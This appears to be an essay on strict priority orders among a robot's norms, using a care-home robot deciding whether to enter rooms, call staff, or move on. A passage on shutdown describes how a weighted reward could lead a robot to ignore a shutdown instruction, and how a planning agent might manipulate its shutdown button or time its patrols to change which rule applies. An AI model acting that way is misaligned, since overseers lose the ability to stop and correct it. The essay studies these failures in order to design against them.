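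John Rawls built the best-known strict order in political philosophy, which ranks liberty first. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* quotes its priority rule, under which a society may restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty, and so not for the sake of wealth. But in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) concedes that such an order cannot in general be strictly correct, though it may be a useful approximation under special conditions. One condition is that the higher principles set definite requirements that a society can actually meet, as equal basic liberties can. Otherwise the lower principles never come into play. This would happen if a higher principle were "maximize total happiness", because there is always a little more happiness to gain.

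The best reply to the argument builds on this condition by having the designer write each higher norm as a requirement that an option either meets or fails. If D requires a nurse to arrive within two minutes, and both ways of calling achieve that, they tie on D, so the robot uses its normal voice. Making exceptions for trivial differences case by case has a drawback, because someone who has to judge which differences are trivial is balancing values again. *Lexical priority* (2015) describes one purpose of Rawls's theory as replacing such intuitive balancing with something systematic.

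The reply works as long as some option meets the requirement. If no nurse can arrive within two minutes, no way of calling meets it. The designer then has to either rank the failures by degree, so that small differences matter again, or treat them all alike, so that the robot has no reason to call at all.

### Small probabilities

Yes-or-no norms also stop producing ties when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot has to stop close to the door to call staff, and there is one chance in 1,000 that it bumps the door open and rolls into the room. The expected violation of H is then 0.001 for calling and 0 for moving on. This difference alone determines the choice, so the robot moves on and leaves the resident without help. With the weights from the previous section, the risk would add only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to a weighted total of 7, and the robot would still call.

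Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace such behaviour to one axiom of decision theory. The standard theory has four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
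- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single number. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent satisfying only the first three may need a list of numbers, compared in strict order.

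The care-home robot violates continuity. Under the order H, D, Q, a call with no risk is better than moving on, and moving on is better than entering. Continuity therefore requires some chance of rolling in at which calling is as good as moving on. No such chance exists, because calling is better than moving on when the chance is zero and worse when it is any higher.

Shakerinava and colleagues state the robot's attitude as an axiom, "Safety First", under which any lottery with a chance of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery. They prove that an agent with such preferences ranks options by their probability of safety and considers other rewards only to break ties. In their example, an agent gives up a large reward to avoid extra moves that each carry a 0.1 chance of disaster. The axiom looks sensible in this example because 0.1 is a large risk. They acknowledge that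 strict priority suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

Absolute moral rules raise the same problem. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how a rule with no exceptions should apply to an act that may or may not break it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the question to every theory that gives some reasons strict priority, and considers three answers:

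- The rule forbids any act with some chance of breaking it. Almost every act has such a chance, so the rule forbids almost everything.
- The rule forbids only acts that are certain to break it. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule almost never applies.
- The rule forbids acts whose chance of breaking it exceeds a threshold. Two acts can then be permissible separately but forbidden together.

The robot's strict order is a comparative version of the first answer. It always selects the act with the least risk of entry, rather than forbidding every risky act. Giving H an infinite weight would make matters worse. Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that expected-value reasoning treats two options as equally bad when each carries some chance of an infinite loss, even if one chance is much greater. On H, the robot would rate a call with a 0.001 risk of entry as no better than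 entering on purpose.

The robot has to choose before it knows how the call will go. This is a problem for the reply that H forbids only actual entry, so that a call that happens to go well breaks no rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the difficulty with a doctor who has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One will probably relieve it. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and the doctor can't tell which is which. The first drug seems the right choice, although one of the others would certainly turn out better.

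A stronger reply is to rewrite H so that it forbids planning to enter rather than ending up inside. The planner can check its own plan with certainty, so calling complies with H, and the robot calls. Huemer discusses a similar move by absolutists who forbid intentional harm to innocent people but not harm as a foreseen side effect. The main objection is that an agent may be certain of its intention but unsure whether the person is innocent. H has a similar problem because it forbids only uninvited entry. If a resident mumbles "come in" and the robot is 99.9% sure it heard correctly, a strict order still keeps it outside. The rewritten rule would also let the robot call even if calling carried a 30% chance that it would roll into the room, provided it didn't plan to enter.

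### Strict priority for shutdown

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, accept that the problem is serious for most norms. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot with "do not kill" at the top of a strict order might refuse to drive to get a coffee. But they defend strict priority for one requirement, that the robot shut down when a person tells it to.

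They argue that a weight cannot replace a strict order because no finite weight is always large enough. Suppose a robot receives 100 points for complying with a shutdown instruction and 60 for each task it completes. It shuts down if one task is left, but if two are left it gains more by ignoring the instruction, since 120 exceeds 100. The designer would have to keep raising the reward as the number of tasks grew. If the reward were infinite, adding task points would not change the total, so the robot could no longer tell a better task from a worse one. A strict order avoids both problems because the robot complies first and then compares tasks.

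Benavoli and colleagues give two reasons why the driving problem does not arise here. The instruction is clear, so the robot has little to interpret, and the consequences of following it are predictable enough for people to prepare for them. For example, when an autopilot switches off, a qualified pilot takes over. Where no qualified person is available, engineers can design the system to enter a safe state.

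In their model the robot chooses whether to comply, so small probabilities don't come up. But if radio reception were slightly worse in the laundry room than in the corridor, a robot that put the probability of compliance first would never collect the laundry, because it might miss an instruction there. The designer can prevent this by defining compliance as obeying the instructions the robot receives.

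The defence does not extend to rule H. The robot can stay outside when staff are nearby, because a nurse will take over as the pilot does, but nobody will take over if the corridor is empty.

### An order for ordinary nights

Operators choose an order with typical cases in mind. On most nights, a noise behind a door is a dropped cup, and a nurse is close by if it is something worse. Ranking H above D then protects privacy with little risk to residents. When no staff are near, the same order leaves a resident without help. The previous section showed that no other strict order of the three norms gives the right result in both situations.

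The best reply is that the norm is at fault rather than the order. Once H includes the previous section's exception for distress when no staff are nearby, the order H, D, Q gives the right choice in both situations. An operator may also want an order that does not change whenever someone mentions an emergency, since a visitor could fake distress to get a door opened. But this reply only works for emergencies that someone foresaw.

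Rawls also limits the priority of liberty by context, giving it full force only under reasonably favourable social conditions. John Horty, the philosopher behind the Order puzzle, went further in *Reasons as Defaults* by letting rules draw conclusions about which rules take priority. An agent then works out its ranking in the same way as it works out its duties. For the care home, a designer might write:

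- on patrol ⇒ H outranks D
- distress, no staff near ⇒ D outranks H
- the second rule overrides the first

With staff nearby, only the first rule applies, so the order is H, D, Q and the robot calls. In an empty corridor the order becomes D, H, Q and the robot enters.

Rules about priority can conflict, in which case the designer needs a further rule to decide between them. The robot will also apply the wrong order if it misreads its situation, for example by mistaking a visitor for a nurse. A robot that plans ahead may try to influence which order applies. Benavoli and colleagues mention a version of this problem for shutdown, in which an agent accepts a loss now to manipulate its shutdown button later. Similarly, a care robot that scores better on D by entering than by calling might learn to patrol when the nurses are elsewhere.

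### Ignoring small risks

Another repair keeps the order fixed but ignores risks that are small enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that ignoring very improbable outcomes would let absolutist moral theories give enough guidance under risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* applies the idea to each rule separately. It replaces the violation of rule r by

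r_risk(x) = max(ρ(x) − γ, 0),

where ρ(x) is the risk that option x poses to the rule, and γ is the highest acceptable risk. Every option at or below γ scores zero. Above γ, only the excess counts.

In the care home, let the risk to H be the expected violation and set the threshold at 0.01:

| Option | Risk to H | Excess over 0.01 | D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the room | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
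| Call staff | 0.001 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Move on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Calling and moving on now tie on H, so D decides between them, and the robot again calls staff. In effect, the threshold turns H into the kind of requirement Rawls had in mind, one that an option can fully meet. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) also uses thresholds to simplify planning. If some of the remaining policies meet a rule's threshold, the planner discards the others and goes on to the next rule. It minimizes risk only for rules whose threshold no remaining policy can meet.

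The earlier paper shows how much the designer's choice of risk measure matters. In its example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Its rules on collisions rank highest, followed by lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. The size of a collision violation is the square of the car's speed on impact.

| Option | Chance of a collision | Violation in a collision | Expected violation | Other rules violated |
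|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Swing out by one metre | 0 | – | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing down makes a collision ten times as likely because some pedestrians think it means they can cross. If the designer accepts no risk, the car brakes hard, and would presumably do so for every group of pedestrians close to the road. If the designer accepts a collision probability of 0.001, the car keeps going. If the designer accepts no risk but lets the car deviate from its lane by a metre, the car steers away from the pedestrians.

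If a designer looks only at the worst case and accepts a violation of up to 200, the car slows down gently, because the worst case is 175 for slowing down and 225 for keeping going. Yet slowing down has an expected violation nearly eight times as high as keeping going. The paper concludes that no option is best under every measure and threshold.

Thresholds also have faults. Below the threshold, the robot accepts the risk for any benefit. If its options tied on D, it would accept a 0.9% chance of rolling into a resident's room just to make slightly less noise. Above the threshold, even small differences in risk decide the choice again. If a wet floor raised the risk of calling from 0.001 to 0.011, the excess over the threshold would be 0.001, and the robot would move on again.

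A robot that may choose at random can also use up its allowance deliberately. Suppose it enters on purpose in 0.9% of cases and calls in the rest. The total risk to H is 0.009 + 0.991 × 0.001 = 0.009991, just within the limit. The expected violation of D falls from 0.3 to 0.991 × 0.3 = 0.2973, so this random policy ranks above always calling. Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policy may have to be random when an agent maximizes reward subject to a limit on another quantity, whereas a strict order without such limits always has a best policy that isn't random. The designer can prevent this by applying the threshold after the robot chooses at random.

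A threshold can seem arbitrary, since it is hard to see why 0.01 should be right and 0.011 wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive one. In his example, someone has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house that afternoon. The game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any such benefit, and breaking one is worse than missing any of them.

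One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. If the chance that the person made the promise is exactly 0.5, painting dominates:

| Value of at least | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A kept promise | 0.5 | 0 |

If the chance is 0.49, the game has a 0.51 probability of reaching 20 and painting has 0.49, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore 0.5, which is far too lenient for rule H because it would let the robot call with a 49% chance of rolling in. Tarsney treats the result as a minimum that leaves room for stricter principles. But making the threshold depend on how serious a violation is moves the theory towards weighing probabilities against stakes, as a system of weights does.

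### A thousand calls

A threshold for single choices does not limit how much risk accumulates over many. If the robot calls staff on 1,000 rounds, each time with a 0.001 chance of rolling into the room (a tenth of the acceptable risk), the chance of at least one entry is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

*Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) makes the same point about left turns across traffic. The risk of any one turn is negligible, but a large fleet of self-driving cars makes so many turns that designers should expect a significant number of injuries. Courts face the problem too. Huemer observes that a court can never punish anyone if no conviction may carry any risk of error. If some risk is acceptable, courts will almost certainly punish some innocent people over time.

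In Jackson and Smith's example, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are each about to set off a separate avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. Shooting a deliberate attacker is a duty, but killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, and each skier may not have noticed the danger. Suppose the prohibition applies only when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 0.1, and each skier has a 0.09 chance of being innocent. Each shot is then within the limit, but shooting both skiers is not, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91² ≈ 0.17.

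Tarsney replies that the threshold applies to each choice separately, so both shots are permissible. This holds even if a single bullet could hit both skiers, because the person still has two choices to make and carries them out with one movement. But if the only possible shot would hit both, there is just one choice, and it exceeds the threshold. Shooting both skiers with one bullet is therefore permissible only if the person could also have shot them separately. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of the view.

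The reply might work for a robot that considers one door at a time, but not for the operator, whose single choice of threshold will govern a thousand calls. The operator could instead set a limit for the whole year. A yearly limit of 0.01 allows ten calls, with a total risk of just under 0.01. The eleventh call would exceed the limit, so the robot would ignore the eleventh resident who cried out, however urgent the cry.

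It seems better to decide first how many accidental entries a year the home can accept, and then work out the limit for each call. With 1,000 calls a year, a limit of 0.001 allows about one accidental entry a year on average. To choose the yearly number, the operator has to weigh one invasion of privacy against up to 1,000 unanswered cries. Designers make the same kind of judgment when they set weights, and a strict order was supposed to make it unnecessary.

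### Ignoring small differences

A threshold also does not remove small differences between options that both exceed it. In the empty corridor, with a threshold of 0.3 on D, calling exceeds the threshold by 0.6 and moving on exceeds it by 0.7, so the robot still calls. Another possible repair is to count a higher norm only when two options differ on it by more than a set amount. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rankings of this kind in 1969 and called them lexicographic semiorders. They can be cyclic, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

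Suppose the robot can call staff from three places. The closer it gets to the door, the more it can hear and report, but the greater its risk of rolling in. The noise is the same at all three.

| Place | Risk to H | D |
|---|---|---|
| A: across the corridor | 0 | 0.9 |
| B: a metre from the door | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| C: right against the door | 0.012 | 0.3 |

If differences of up to 0.01 on H do not count, B is better than A, because they tie on H and B does better on D. For the same reason, C is better than B. But A and C differ by 0.012 on H, so A is better than C. A robot that kept comparing its position with the alternatives would move from A to B to C and back to A, and never settle on a place to call from.

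A threshold of 0.01 on each option's own risk avoids this. A and B stay within the threshold and C exceeds it by 0.002, so the order is B, A, C. Each option gets one number for H that does not depend on the other options, so the ranking cannot form a cycle. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* proves this for any choice of risk measures and thresholds, even when the designer leaves some rules unranked.

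Measuring the tolerance from the best available option also prevents circles, but it makes the choice depend on irrelevant alternatives. With all three places available, the lowest risk is 0, so A and B remain and the robot picks B. If a trolley blocks A, which the robot would not have chosen anyway, the lowest risk becomes 0.006, so B and C remain and the robot picks C instead.

Rounding violations into bands, as one of the planners for self-driving cars does, is safer because each option's band depends only on its own violation. It would also fix the empty corridor case, because 0.9 and 1 could fall in the same band on D. But if a band ended at 0.75, the difference between 0.74 and 0.76 would still outweigh any amount of noise.

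### Leaving norms unranked

A partial order avoids some perverse results by leaving norms unranked when nobody is confident about how to rank them. In the previous section, ranking D above Q and leaving H unranked against both ensured that the robot would either enter or call. That result depended on a tie between calling and moving on under H. With a 0.001 risk of rolling in, moving on does better on H, and no higher norm makes up for the difference, so moving on becomes acceptable again. A threshold of 0.01 on H restores the tie and rules out moving on.

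Planners also tend to need a complete order. Wongpiromsarn fills the gaps before planning starts. This can always be done without contradicting the rulebook's existing preferences, and the best policy under the completed order is also one of the best under the original. But there may be several ways to complete the order. In the care home, with the threshold in place, the robot calls if H is put first and enters if D is. An engineer who completes the order to get the planner running may therefore make a decision that the operator left to the nurses.
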